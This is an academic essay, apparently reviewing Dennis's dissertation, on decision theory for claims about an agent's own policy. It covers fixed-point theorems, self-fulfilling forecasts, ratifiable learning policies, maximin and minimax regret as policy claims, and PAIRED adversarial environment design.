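On the agent-referential reading, the agent believes the bit is 1 while considering one guess and 0 while considering the other, even though the bit is fixed before the agent chooses. Critics of evidential decision theory would call this the pessimistic counterpart of wishful thinking.

Gallow makes the criticism with an example about Christmas presents. Santa has left one gift for the agent and one for the agent's sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent may put a decorative sticker on either gift. The sticker has no effect on who opens the gift. An oracle then says that the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. The agent values getting the toy at 1 and the coal at 0.

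If the agent applies the oracle's claim to each option, putting the sticker on its own gift is worth 1 and putting it on the sister's gift is worth 0. Hitchcock's theory gives the same values. Orthodox causal decision theory gives both options equal value, because the sticker cannot change what is in either box. Gallow defends the orthodox answer, arguing that the agent controls what it will have reason to believe about the gifts and easily mistakes this for control over the gifts. David Lewis called such behaviour "managing the news".

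Gallow suggests looking at the decision from the point of view of someone who knows more. Suppose the sister has the sticker. She values the toy at $100 and must pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. An observer who can see inside the boxes would consider the payment a waste. If her gift contains the toy, she will get it anyway, and if it contains coal, the sticker will not help.

An evidential decision theorist can reply that, if the oracle is right, everyone who pays gets a toy and is $10 better off, while everyone who puts the sticker on the other gift gets coal. A causal decision theorist would answer that the people who paid would have had the toy without paying. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, and the oracle does not resolve it.

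Gallow's test is less damaging to the agent-referential reading in guess the bit, because there the agent's policy does affect what it gets. Suppose the observer can see that the bit is 1. Tossing a coin is then better than guessing 0 but worse than guessing 1, so if the agent was about to guess 0, the claim has led it to a better policy. The observer can see that the agent is wrong to think it would also lose by guessing 1, but the agent cannot tell which guess would lose.

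Stern proposes a way for causal decision theorists to use this kind of evidence without treating the choice as information about its independent causes. In the burglary example, the agent should condition on some outside intervention having brought the door down regardless of what the agent or the burglar does, rather than on the door being down. Kicking the door then gives no reassurance about the burglar, so the agent has no reason to hurt its foot. Stern claims that causal decision theory should recommend not kicking, but doesn't say whether that is the right choice.

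Stern's method is hard to apply to "you will guess wrong" because a guess is wrong only if it differs from the bit, whereas a door can fall for many reasons. If the agent is certain that its guess of 0 is wrong, it must also be certain that the bit is 1, so an outside intervention could not make that guess wrong while leaving the bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

That inference is sound, because if the claim is true and the agent is going to guess 0, the bit is 1. Evaluating the policies requires a further assumption, that the claim would still have been true if the agent had guessed something else. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how the speaker knows the claim is true. A speaker who has seen the bit and predicted the agent's guess knows only that this guess will lose. If the agent had guessed differently, the speaker would have had no reason to make the claim. The strategy-referential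 reading suits a claim made on that basis.

A speaker who tells a friend "you will lose money on the stock market" usually has a different kind of evidence. The speaker may not know which shares the friend has in mind, but knows that people with the friend's level of knowledge tend to pick badly. This evidence applies to the friend's next plan as well as the current one, which supports the agent-referential reading. But if the friend copies the trades of a fund manager who has consistently made money, the poor record of people who choose their own shares is no longer good evidence that the plan will fail.

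## Circularity, consistency and when the readings agree

The strategy-referential reading is circular, so an agent that uses it needs a policy that is a best response to its belief, and a belief that gives probability 1 to worlds in which the claim is true of that policy. Such a pair is a fixed point, and a claim that has one is consistent.

Dennis proves that a wide class of claims is consistent. But the proof does not start from any particular agent's prior, and this makes a large difference to the agent with the broken engine.

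### The conditions for a fixed point

Dennis's Theorem 4 covers decisions with finitely many actions and parameters, and puts two conditions on the claim F. The first is unilateral consistency, which means that for every policy, the claim is true in at least one world. The second is that F is closed, which means that if a series of policy–world pairs in F comes ever closer to some pair, that pair is also in F. "You have less than an even chance" is not closed, because pairs with chances of 0.49, 0.499 and so on satisfy it but approach a pair with a chance of exactly 0.5, which does not. Changing the claim to "You have at most an even chance" adds the pairs at exactly 0.5 and makes it closed.

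If both conditions hold, there is a belief B and a policy σ such that σ is a best response to B, and B assigns probability 1 to the claim being true of σ. B is the same whichever policy the agent considers.

The proof uses a procedure that takes any belief and policy and returns a set of new belief-policy pairs. Each new pair combines a belief that is certain of the claim for the old policy with a best response to the old belief. A fixed point is a pair that is among its own results. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists under three conditions. The procedure must always return at least one pair, which unilateral consistency ensures. Any mixture of two returned pairs must also be a returned pair, which holds because mixing two best responses gives another best response, and mixing two beliefs that are certain of the claim gives another such belief. Finally, the results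 must contain their own limits, which closedness ensures.

Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium has the same structure. Dennis points out that Nash's result would follow from Theorem 4, using the claim that the opponents play a best response to the agent's policy.

The written proof has a small gap because it treats the possible beliefs as a finite-dimensional space, but a belief is a distribution over infinitely many worlds. This is easy to repair. Expected utility depends only on the average of those worlds, which is a finite list of probabilities, so the same argument works on the averages.

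Dennis shows what can go wrong without closedness by modifying the claim "the world is one of the worst for your policy" in guess the bit. The original claim has a fixed point in which the agent tosses a coin and considers both values of the bit equally likely. Dennis first adds that somebody chose the bit in advance. The fixed point remains, because the agent can still be unsure which value they chose. Dennis then adds that the bit is 0 whenever the agent's policy would do equally well against either value.

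Now no policy works. If the agent guesses 0 more than half the time, the claim implies that the bit is 1, so the agent should always guess 1. If it guesses 0 half the time or less, the claim implies that the bit is 0, so it should always guess 0. The new claim is not closed, because it pairs a bit of 1 with policies that guess 0 with probability 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, but not with their limit, the policy that guesses 0 with probability 0.5.

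However, an agent can consistently believe some claims that are not closed. One is "You have less than an even chance of fixing the engine yourself", which an agent can consistently believe if it gives each of the six faults a probability of one sixth and pays the mechanic.

### Fixed points that an agent cannot reach

Some agents cannot believe a claim even though it has a consistent fixed point. Dennis's first example is an optimal agent that always breaks ties the same way, say by guessing 0. In guess the bit, the only fixed point for "the world is one of the worst for your policy" is the coin toss, which the agent has no reason to prefer to either guess. If the agent thinks both values are equally likely, it guesses 0, and the claim then implies that the bit is 1. If it believes that, it guesses 1, and the claim implies that the bit is 0. So no belief is consistent with the policy it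 produces. The agent-referential reading avoids this problem because it makes the coin toss strictly better than either guess.

In the second example, the agent would act correctly if it held the right belief, but it cannot reach that belief by conditioning. Dennis adds an option to abstain:

| | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Abstain | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Dennis sets the payoff for abstaining at 0.1, but the example fails with that number. Tossing a coin earns ½ on average whatever the bit is, so no optimal agent would abstain for 0.1. The example needs a payoff above ½, such as the 0.6 in this table.

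The agent is 99 per cent sure that the bit is fixed at 0 and assigns the remaining 1 per cent to the bit being set by a fair coin toss, so it plans to guess 0. A speaker says "if you guess, you will most likely be wrong", which Dennis formalises as at most an even chance of guessing correctly. The claim is consistent because an agent sure that a fair coin toss set the bit would abstain, and the claim is true of any agent that abstains.

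But this agent cannot become sure that the coin is fair. If it expects to abstain, the claim is true in both worlds, so the agent is still 99 per cent sure that the bit is 0 and prefers to guess. If it expects to guess 0, the claim rules out the fixed bit and leaves only the fair coin, so the agent prefers to abstain. Randomising doesn't help, because the claim leaves only the fair coin if the agent guesses 0 more than half the time, and otherwise leaves both worlds.

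### The engine under the strategy-referential reading

Dennis analyzes the engine example only under the agent-referential reading, and mentions that the fixed-point version raises subtle issues. Under that version, if the agent expects to pay the mechanic, it has no chance of fixing the engine itself, whatever the fault is. "You have at most an even chance of fixing the engine yourself" is then true in every world, so the agent learns nothing from it. The agent returns to its original prior, under which draining the fuel is worth 22.5 and paying is worth 20, so it drains the fuel instead of paying.

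The agent's other plans fail too:

| Policy the agent expects to adopt | Fault the claim rules out | Best response to the new belief |
|---|---|---|
| Drain the fuel | Water in the fuel | Clear the air intake |
| Clear the air intake | Blocked air intake | Drain the fuel |
| Make one of the other four repairs | The fault that repair would fix | Drain the fuel |
| Pay the mechanic | None | Drain the fuel |

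A randomised policy has the same effect as one of these rows. The claim rules out a fault only if the agent makes the matching repair more than half the time, which can be true of at most one repair. So no fixed point is reachable from this prior. The wording that closed the coin-toss loophole, "if you try, you will probably fail", doesn't help either, because an agent that pays never tries.

This is compatible with Theorem 4. The claim is closed and unilaterally consistent, and it has a fixed point in which the agent gives each fault a probability of one sixth and pays the mechanic. But the agent's prior makes water ten times as probable as a blocked intake. Conditioning can rule out one of these faults or preserve the ratio of their probabilities, but it cannot make them equally probable.

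The same difficulty arises for any prior over the six faults. If the claim rules out a fault, the agent must be making the matching repair more than half the time. But that repair is now worth nothing, so the agent would do better to pay. At a fixed point, the claim therefore rules out nothing. Under this reading, an agent can believe the claim only if it would have adopted a suitable policy without hearing the claim, so being told "You will not fix the engine" never persuades it to call a mechanic.

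The agent that heard the claim four times eventually paid. By then it gave even odds to the spark plug and the timing, and this belief together with paying is a fixed point of the kind Theorem 4 describes. The agent reached this belief by remembering what it had learned about each abandoned plan. The strategy-referential formula starts again from the original prior and applies the claim only to the policy the agent finally adopts, so it leaves out that information. An agent could simulate the four rounds after hearing the claim once, but it would then be assuming that the claim was true of each plan it rejected, which is close to the agent-referential reading.

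### Claims that make themselves true

With other claims, an agent may have a fixed point for each of two contradictory statements. Dennis's example is a game called "invest or safety":

| | Good market | Bad market |
|---|---|---|
| Risky investment | 2 | 0 |
| Safe investment | 1 | 1 |

The agent gives probability one third each to a market that is certain to be good, one that is certain to be bad, and one that is equally likely to be either. The risky investment and the safe one are each worth 1 on average. The agent might hear that the risky investment pays out more often than the safe one protects against losses, or the opposite. If r is the probability that the agent takes the risk and g is the probability of a good market, Dennis's formulas for the two claims simplify to r + g > 1 and r + g < 1, which cannot both be true.

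Suppose the market really has an even chance of being good. If the agent hears the first claim and expects to take the risk, it can rule out the market that is certain to be bad. The average probability of a good market rises to three quarters, so the risky investment is worth 1.5 and the agent takes it. The first claim is true because r + g is 1.5. If the agent hears the second claim and expects to play safe, it can rule out the market that is certain to be good. The risky investment is worth only 0.5, so the agent plays safe, and the second claim is true because r + g is 0.5.

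Dennis concludes that advice is often self-confirming. The example also shows that a true claim can make an agent's estimate worse. The agent started with the correct average probability of one half and ended with three quarters or one quarter, although the claim ruled out only a world that was not the real one. The worse estimate does no harm here because both investments really are worth 1, but it would matter if someone then offered the agent a larger bet on the market.

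These two claims do not meet the conditions of Theorem 4. Neither is closed, and an agent that always plays safe could refute the first in any market, because g cannot exceed 1. The conditions are therefore sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary. The example also depends heavily on the strict inequality. If the first claim were "at least as often", an agent that took the risk could not rule out the market that is certain to be bad, and would learn nothing.

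### When both readings allow the same choice

Dennis's Theorem 5 gives conditions under which a policy chosen under the agent-referential reading is also consistent under the strategy-referential one. The claim must again be closed and unilaterally consistent, and it must not "assist suboptimal strategies".

A claim assists a suboptimal policy σ if there is another policy σ′ that does better than σ in the worlds the agent expects when considering σ, and also does better in the worlds it expects when considering σ′, but σ looks better when the agent judges each policy by its own worlds:

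U(σ, B(σ)) < U(σ′, B(σ))

U(σ, B(σ′)) < U(σ′, B(σ′))

U(σ, B(σ)) > U(σ′, B(σ′))

The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma with a matching opponent, in which an agent should cooperate under the agent-referential reading. Cooperation is a dominated policy, and no optimal agent would adopt it under the strategy-referential reading.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent-referential choice σ is not a best response to any belief that is certain of the claim for σ. Then some other policy σ′ beats σ under all those beliefs. Suppose the agent shifts slightly from σ towards σ′. Because the claim is closed, a small enough shift leads to worlds close to ones the claim allows for σ, where moving towards σ′ is still an improvement. If σ still looks better when the agent judges each policy by its own worlds, the claim is assisting a suboptimal policy, which the theorem excludes.

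The argument does not account for ties. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, the agent gets 1 if both players make the same move, 2 if it defects alone and 0 if it cooperates alone. Defecting still dominates, but if the opponent matches every policy the agent considers, all policies are worth exactly 1. Cooperating then looks no better than defecting, so the claim does not assist a suboptimal policy under Dennis's definition. Yet an agent that breaks ties in favour of cooperating will still adopt a policy that the strategy-referential reading forbids. The theorem needs a stricter definition that also excludes such ties.

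Even when the theorem holds, the two readings can lead to different choices. In "biased guess the bit", a correct guess of 0 is worth twice as much as a correct guess of 1:

| | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Guess 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent initially thinks that somebody fixed the bit at 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then hears "you are likely to guess right", which Dennis formalises as the claim that the world is one of the best for the agent's policy. Under the strategy-referential reading, an agent that always guesses 0 concludes that the bit is 0, expects to earn 2 and has no reason to change. An agent that always guesses 1 likewise concludes that the bit is 1, but expects to earn only 1. Under the agent-referential reading, the agent compares these two outcomes and always guesses 0.

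Dennis lists a third fixed point in which the agent tosses a fair coin and believes the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This is a mistake, because under that belief guessing 0 is worth 1 and guessing 1 is worth 1/2. In the correct third fixed point, the agent guesses 0 with probability 1/3 and assigns probability 1/3 to the bit being 0, which makes each guess worth 2/3. The agent cannot reach this fixed point from its prior, because the claim is true of this policy in both worlds and the agent therefore learns nothing from the claim.

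Dennis suggests making the readings agree by adding a rule that an agent should choose the best available fixed point. This is reasonable if the claim is reliable whatever the agent does. But suppose the speaker has seen that the bit is 1. An agent that always picks the best fixed point will guess 0 and earn nothing, which makes the claim false. The speaker could truthfully make the same claim to an agent that was going to settle on 1.

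Dennis recommends the agent-referential reading in practice, even to people who think the other reading is more proper, because it avoids the circularity and often leads to a compatible choice. Compatibility is a weak condition, though. In the engine example, paying is a best response to some belief that is certain of the claim, such as one that gives each fault probability one sixth, but not to any belief the agent can reach from its own prior. A stronger reason to use the agent-referential reading in this example is that it gives the agent a usable belief, which the other reading does not.

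### Forecasts that stay true once published

Economists had studied a similar circularity long before. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a forecast can still come true if people change their behaviour after hearing it. Herbert Simon considered the same problem for election polls that year. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes their distinction between a private prediction, which does not affect events, and a public one, which may affect them. If R(ŷ) is the outcome after someone publishes the forecast ŷ, the forecast is correct when ŷ = R(ŷ).

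Suppose some voters like to support the underdog, so a candidate's share of the vote is 90 per cent minus half the published forecast. If a pollster publishes 70 per cent, the candidate gets 55. If the pollster publishes 60 per cent, the candidate gets 60, and the forecast is correct.

For the general case, Simon plots the outcome against the forecast, both running from 0 to 1. The curve for R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast there will come true. For several quantities at once, the argument relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

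A break in the response to a forecast can remove the fixed point. If the candidate's supporters stay at home whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or more, the candidate might get 40 per cent after such a forecast and 60 per cent after a lower one. No forecast would then be correct. The Probabilistic Liar has a similar break at one half. An agent's best response can also jump from one action to another, but at the jump the agent is indifferent, so every mixture of the two actions is a best response. These mixtures fill the gap, which is why Dennis uses Kakutani's theorem for set-valued procedures instead of Brouwer's.

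People have questioned whether real reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think the continuity assumption conflicts with how societies work and conclude that the 1954 results rarely apply. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) claims to refute Simon. Another objection is that Simon had no right to use continuous variables, presumably because voters come in whole numbers. This may matter little in a large electorate, since a forecast that is wrong by one vote is still good. A sudden change in turnout at 50 per cent is a more serious problem.

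Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) studies a model of market exchange under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Finding a correct forecast is also a problem. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast, so one may exist without any forecaster ever discovering it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly notes that the 1954 paper addressed whether a solution exists but not how to compute it. By contrast, the agent with the broken engine may know about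 the fixed point and still be unable to reach it by conditioning on the claim.

Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits" from "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. Trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors who withdraw their money because they expect a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not, because people's expectations produce the outcome. In "invest or safety", the claim also helps to make itself true, but it changes only the agent's choice, not the market.

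### Policies a learner can settle on

In the forecasting models, the world reacts to what someone publishes. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose environment reacts to their policy, and gives self-driving cars as an example. On a single day, careful driving may be safer and add little time to the trip. But other drivers may cut in front of the cars more often once they learn that the cars are always careful, so a policy of careful driving can have worse results than one careful day would suggest.

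Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward when the environment is reacting to that same policy. A fixed point under the strategy-referential reading has the same structure, because the agent compares its options while holding the world fixed at what its actual policy implies. Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists if the rewards and the transitions between states change continuously with the policy. Like Dennis's existence proof, theirs uses Kakutani's theorem.

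A ratifiable policy is not always a good one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the agent's probability p of taking one box. Taking one box is worth 10p on average and taking both is worth 5 + 10p, so for any fixed policy, taking both is better by 5. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to take both boxes every time, which earns 5, while always taking one box would earn 10.

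Another example is a coordination game in which both players get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they choose differently. If the opponent uses the same policy as the agent, the three ratifiable policies are always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability one third. These match the corrected fixed points of biased guess the bit, which has the same payoffs.

The learning agents in the paper estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be strongly ratifiable. But the agent may never settle. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. One common type of learner, the counterpart of Dennis's stubborn agent, almost always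 takes the action that currently looks best and explores only occasionally, so it never gives the two cities equal probability.

Another type of learner, called softmax, gives higher probability to actions with higher estimated values and can mix them freely. In a modified Death in Damascus where the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, simulated softmax learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their exploration slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. A learner that comes close to this mixture tends to move away again, and they prove that softmax learners of this kind almost surely never converge to it.

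These agents differ from Dennis's because they learn from repeated rewards instead of a statement, and because the environment responds to their policy. They can also try an action and see what happens, while the agent with the broken engine gets only one attempt.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

If there are several fixed points, something has to determine which one the agent adopts. Abram Demski describes a proposal called fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) and credits its ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. A FixDT agent starts with a function b rather than a single probability distribution. For any distribution p that the agent might adopt, b(p) gives the probabilities that would be appropriate if it adopted p. The agent must choose a distribution for which b(p) = p, and if there are several, it chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

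In James's leap across the chasm, for example, every level of confidence is a fixed point, and a FixDT agent would choose complete confidence. Demski suggests requiring b to be continuous so that a fixed point always exists.

FixDT can also treat actions as self-fulfilling beliefs. An engineer might wire a robot's motor to switch on whenever the robot is confident enough that the motor will switch on. The robot would then start the motor by adopting that confidence, without a separate list of actions. Its prediction and its decision would be the same thing, whereas Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction.

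Demski is pessimistic about whether an agent could learn which beliefs are self-fulfilling. Suppose there are two fixed points, one good and one bad, and the agent gives enough weight to a false hypothesis that every belief is pulled halfway towards the bad one. The good fixed point then disappears from its options, and it adopts the bad one. At the bad fixed point, the false and true hypotheses make the same predictions, so experience never corrects the mistake. Demski accepts that any agent can miss a good option it never tries, but adds that a FixDT agent cannot test a fixed point it doesn't already believe in without breaking the rule b(p) = p.

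Some fixed points are also easier to learn than others. When an agent's belief is near a fixed point, hypotheses that predict that point gain weight if the outcome falls even closer to it and lose weight if the outcome falls farther away. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs and finds that there are always about 5 per cent more than it predicted. Honest corrections raise its forecasts, which causes more runs, even if a forecast of no runs would also have come true. The fixed points an agent can learn may therefore be the worst ones.

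*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives a reason not to let an AI forecaster choose the fixed point it likes best. It considers procedures in which the forecaster treats the outcome as given, picks the most accurate forecast for it, and then repeats the process with the outcome that the new forecast would cause. This resembles the strategy-referential reading, where the agent holds the world fixed while it compares policies. If the process converges, the final forecast is honest, and which fixed point it reaches depends on things like the starting point. The paper suggests that this could be safer because the system would not be steering events towards a goal of its own. However, the news network could end up honestly forecasting a wave of bank runs that a different honest forecast would have prevented.

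## Worst-case and regret objectives as claims about the policy

Some common objectives in AI already work like claims about an agent's own policy. Under maximin, an agent chooses the policy whose worst possible result is best. Under minimax regret, it chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward in a world and the highest reward any policy could get there. Designers use these objectives when they don't trust themselves to assign every world a probability. Dennis interprets maximin as the claim "the world is one of the worst for your policy", and minimax regret as "the policy is likely to incur high loss". The translation is exact for maximin, but for regret it fails under the agent-referential reading, which Dennis recommends in practice.

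### Deciding what to leave out

Dennis calls the choice a designer faces a specification design problem. The designer knows the true world w but can only write certain specifications, which may not include an exact description of w. A fixed solution method turns each specification P into a policy σ_P, and the designer picks the specification whose policy performs best in w.

Let σ* be the best policy for w, and let σ_C be the policy the machine would compute from P with its false statements corrected. The specification error then splits into underspecification error, in the first bracket, and misspecification error, in the second:

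U(σ*, w) − U(σ_P, w) = [U(σ*, w) − U(σ_C, w)] + [U(σ_C, w) − U(σ_P, w)]

Misspecification error can be negative, because some false statements help the agent. For example, an agent that wrongly believes nobody can beat the market leaves its savings in the bank. If the designer corrects this to "some traders consistently beat the market", the agent may start trading and lose money.

The value of a true statement depends on what else the specification contains. Dennis imagines a test with two true-or-false questions. If the machine earns 10 for getting at least one right, it earns 7.5 on average by guessing. Telling it one answer adds 2.5, and telling it the other then adds nothing. If the machine must get both right to earn the 10, it earns only 2.5 on average by guessing. The first answer again adds 2.5, but the second now adds 5.

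In a longer example, the designer faces many separate rounds of guess the bit, each with its own prize and a safe option that pays a fixed amount. The designer can state the probability of each bit, but only with some random error. It makes sense to start with the rounds where the prize is large and the probability is close to 0 or 1, because a small error there won't change the machine's choice. As these rounds run out, each additional probability the designer states brings less benefit and more risk, until stating another would do more harm than good. The designer should then stop, even though the specification is incomplete.

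The machine still needs a rule for whatever the designer leaves out. In this example it treats both values of an unspecified bit as equally likely, following the principle of insufficient reason, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace. It could instead use maximin, proposed by Abraham Wald, or minimax regret, proposed by Leonard Savage.

### Whether chess calls for a non-Bayesian agent

Dennis uses chess to argue that a Bayesian designer may do best by building a non-Bayesian agent. To build a Bayesian chess program, the designer has to describe how the opponent is likely to play. Dennis argues that any simple model of an opponent will play imperfectly, and that a program optimized against that model need not play perfectly itself. It might rely on a trap that works against the model but loses to a master. A program that plays well against the worst-case opponent will play well against anyone,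 so the designer would rather ask for the best worst-case result than write down a simple prior.

The obstacle in this argument can be overcome in principle. The designer could give the program a prior under which its opponent plays perfectly, and the program would then avoid every move that a perfect player would punish.

This prior would also be short to write. A perfect player considers every continuation to the end of the game and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. A programmer could define such a player in a short program, although no computer could finish running it. Dennis's framework deliberately sets computation aside and assumes that machines can solve any problem someone specifies. By that standard a perfect opponent is a simple model, so not every simple model plays imperfectly.

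If the program's prior assigns probability 1 to the opponent following one particular perfect strategy, the program has no reason to prepare for other moves. The designer could fix this by giving every other legal move a small probability.

Guess the bit is a better example than chess for Dennis's conclusion. The maximin policy there is to toss a fair coin. But under an ordinary prior, a mixture never does better than the best of its parts, so no such prior can make the agent prefer the coin toss to both guesses. At most, the designer can make the agent indifferent by telling it that both values of the bit are equally likely. Chess doesn't have this problem because both players can see the whole board, so perfect play doesn't require randomising.

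In any finite problem, a maximin policy is a best response to at least one prior, called a least favourable prior. That prior depends on the payoffs, so a designer who writes it out as a list of numbers may have to recalculate it whenever an action or a price changes, even though the instruction to prepare for the worst stays the same.

### How the worst-case claim leads to maximin

Suppose an agent applies "the world is one of the worst for your policy" to every policy it considers, as the agent-referential reading requires. When it considers σ, it keeps only the worlds in which σ earns least, so its expected utility is

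U(σ, B′(σ)) = min_w U(σ, w)

The agent picks the policy for which this number is highest, which is the definition of maximin.

Under the strategy-referential reading, the agent needs a fixed point. Let σ* be the policy at the fixed point, and let b be the average of the worlds the agent considers possible. Then for every policy σ and every world w,

U(σ, b) ≤ U(σ*, b) ≤ U(σ*, w)

The left-hand inequality holds because σ* is a best response to the agent's belief, and the right-hand one because that belief contains only worlds that are worst for σ*. Together they describe an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in which an opponent chooses the world and gains whatever the agent loses. No policy earns more than U(σ*, b) in world b, so none can guarantee more. Since σ* earns at least that much in every world, it is a maximin policy, and the two readings give the same value.

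However, they require different things of the prior. Under the agent-referential reading, the prior must give positive probability to a worst world for each policy, or Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. An average of several outcomes can't be lower than the lowest of them, so there is always a worst world in which all the facts are settled. It is therefore enough for a designer to list the possible parameters θ and give each one any positive probability.

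This saves work, but a disaster with a probability of one in a million can then affect the choice as much as a likely one. If there are infinitely many parameters, each may have probability zero, and the designer would have to weaken the claim to something like "the world is close to the worst for your policy".

Under the strategy-referential reading, the weights do matter. Suppose an agent playing guess the bit thinks that somebody fixed the bit in advance, and gives 0 a probability of 0.6. If it expects to toss a coin, the claim is true in both worlds, so its probability for 0 stays at 0.6 and it prefers to guess 0. If it expects to guess 0, it concludes that the bit is 1. The agent can reach the fixed point only if it starts with a probability of one half. The designer would therefore have to supply the least favourable prior, which the claim was supposed to make unnecessary.

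### Why the same approach fails for regret

In this example, policy A risks earning nothing in exchange for a larger prize:

| | World 1 | World 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 1, in world 2 |
| Policy B | 6 | 1 | 4, in world 1 |

An agent that follows minimax regret and chooses only between these two policies picks A, because A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 4. Suppose instead that someone tells a Bayesian agent, "you are in the world where your regret is largest", and the agent applies this to each policy. When it considers A, it believes it is in world 2 and expects to earn 0. When it considers B, it believes it is in world 1 and expects to earn 6, so it picks B.

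The reason is that a policy's utility in a world depends on its regret and on how much is available there. If M(w) is the most that any policy can earn in world w, then

U(σ, w) = M(w) − regret(σ, w)

The agent compares a regret of 10 − 4 = 6 for B with 1 − 1 = 0 for A. B has the larger regret, but in a world where much more utility is available. Maximising utility after hearing the claim is the same as minimising the largest regret only if M(w) is the same in all the worlds being compared.

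Randomising narrows the difference in this example. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its regret is 4(1 − p) in world 1 and p in world 2. These are equal when p is 0.8, so the minimax regret policy chooses A 80 per cent of the time and has a largest regret of 0.8. An agent that has heard the claim believes it is in world 1 as long as p is below 0.8, and its expected utility is then 6 + 4p. This approaches 9.2 as p approaches 0.8, but at exactly 0.8 the two worlds tie, world 2 becomes possible again, and the expected utility drops. So the agent gets close to the minimax regret policy but has no best choice of p.

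With more worlds and policies, even this near-agreement can disappear. Suppose we add a world 3, where A and B both earn 100, and a policy C that earns 6, 0 and 95 in the three worlds. A does at least as well as C everywhere, and the minimax regret policy never uses C. But C has its largest regret, 5, in world 3, so an agent that has heard the claim expects to earn 95 from C. If the agent can randomise, it can expect about 99, but the claim still gives it a reason to choose C, wastefully, at least 19 per cent of the time, because that keeps its largest regret in world 3.

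The strategy-referential reading avoids this mistake because it requires the agent to keep its belief about the world fixed while it compares policies. The average of M(w) is then the same for every policy, so maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising expected regret. The argument for the worst-case claim applies with regret in place of loss, and any fixed point is a minimax regret policy.

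The prior is again the difficulty. In the two-world example, the agent is willing to randomise between A and B only if it gives world 1 a probability of 0.2. If it starts with a probability of one half, it can't reach the fixed point. So the agent-referential reading gives the wrong policy, while the strategy-referential reading gives the right one only if the agent already has a suitable prior.

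### A correction to the beliefs

In an appendix, Dennis constructs beliefs that do lead to minimax regret for an agent that judges each policy by a separate distribution over worlds. To remove the advantage of rich worlds, Dennis first chooses a baseline distribution for each policy so that all policies have the same expected utility, which could be 5 in the example with A and B. For each policy, Dennis then moves probability towards or away from the world where its regret is largest, until its expected utility has fallen by the amount of that regret.

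| | Baseline probability of world 1 | Adjusted probability of world 1 | Expected utility after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Policy B | 0.8 | 0 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

The agent now picks A. In other problems, the designer may have to scale down all the regrets by the same factor to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. Dennis treats policies separately if they are so bad that no common baseline exists.

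The construction is correct for this example, but it no longer matches the English claim. An agent considering B is now certain that it is in world 2, where B has no regret. Dennis moves probability away from world 1 because B earns more there than the baseline of 5. To write these beliefs, the designer must first calculate the largest regret of every policy, and by then already knows which policy to choose.

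Another result in the dissertation suggests that such constructions are easy to find. Dennis proves that beliefs that vary with the policy can reproduce almost any ranking of the deterministic policies in a finite problem. The ranking must put one policy below another if the first policy's best outcome is worse than the second's worst, and it must treat two policies as equal if both are certain to produce the same outcome. Many rules, both sensible and foolish, meet these conditions, so the fact that minimax regret meets them is weak evidence that it is naturally a claim about the policy.

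A designer could more simply correct the utilities instead of the beliefs. Subtracting M(w) from every payoff in world w turns A's payoffs into 0 and −1, and B's into −4 and 0. An agent told that "the world is one of the worst for your policy" then expects −1 from A and −4 from B, and picks A. The designer must know the best achievable result in each world, but doesn't have to construct a separate belief for each policy.

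### Training against an adversary

In complex problems, nobody knows the best achievable result in each world, so a designer has to estimate regret. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which Dennis and colleagues first published in 2020, does this during training. The designer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm fills them in. Dennis and colleagues call this problem unsupervised environment design.

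The simplest method is domain randomisation, which chooses the open features at random. Random walls rarely form anything like a real maze, so an agent trained this way gets little practice at difficult navigation. Another method trains an adversary to build environments in which the agent does badly. The adversary can succeed by walling off the goal, which teaches the agent nothing because every policy fails.

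PAIRED adds a second agent, the antagonist, which works with the adversary. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train. For each environment the adversary builds, both agents make several attempts. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. It rewards the adversary and the antagonist for a high estimate and the protagonist for a low one.

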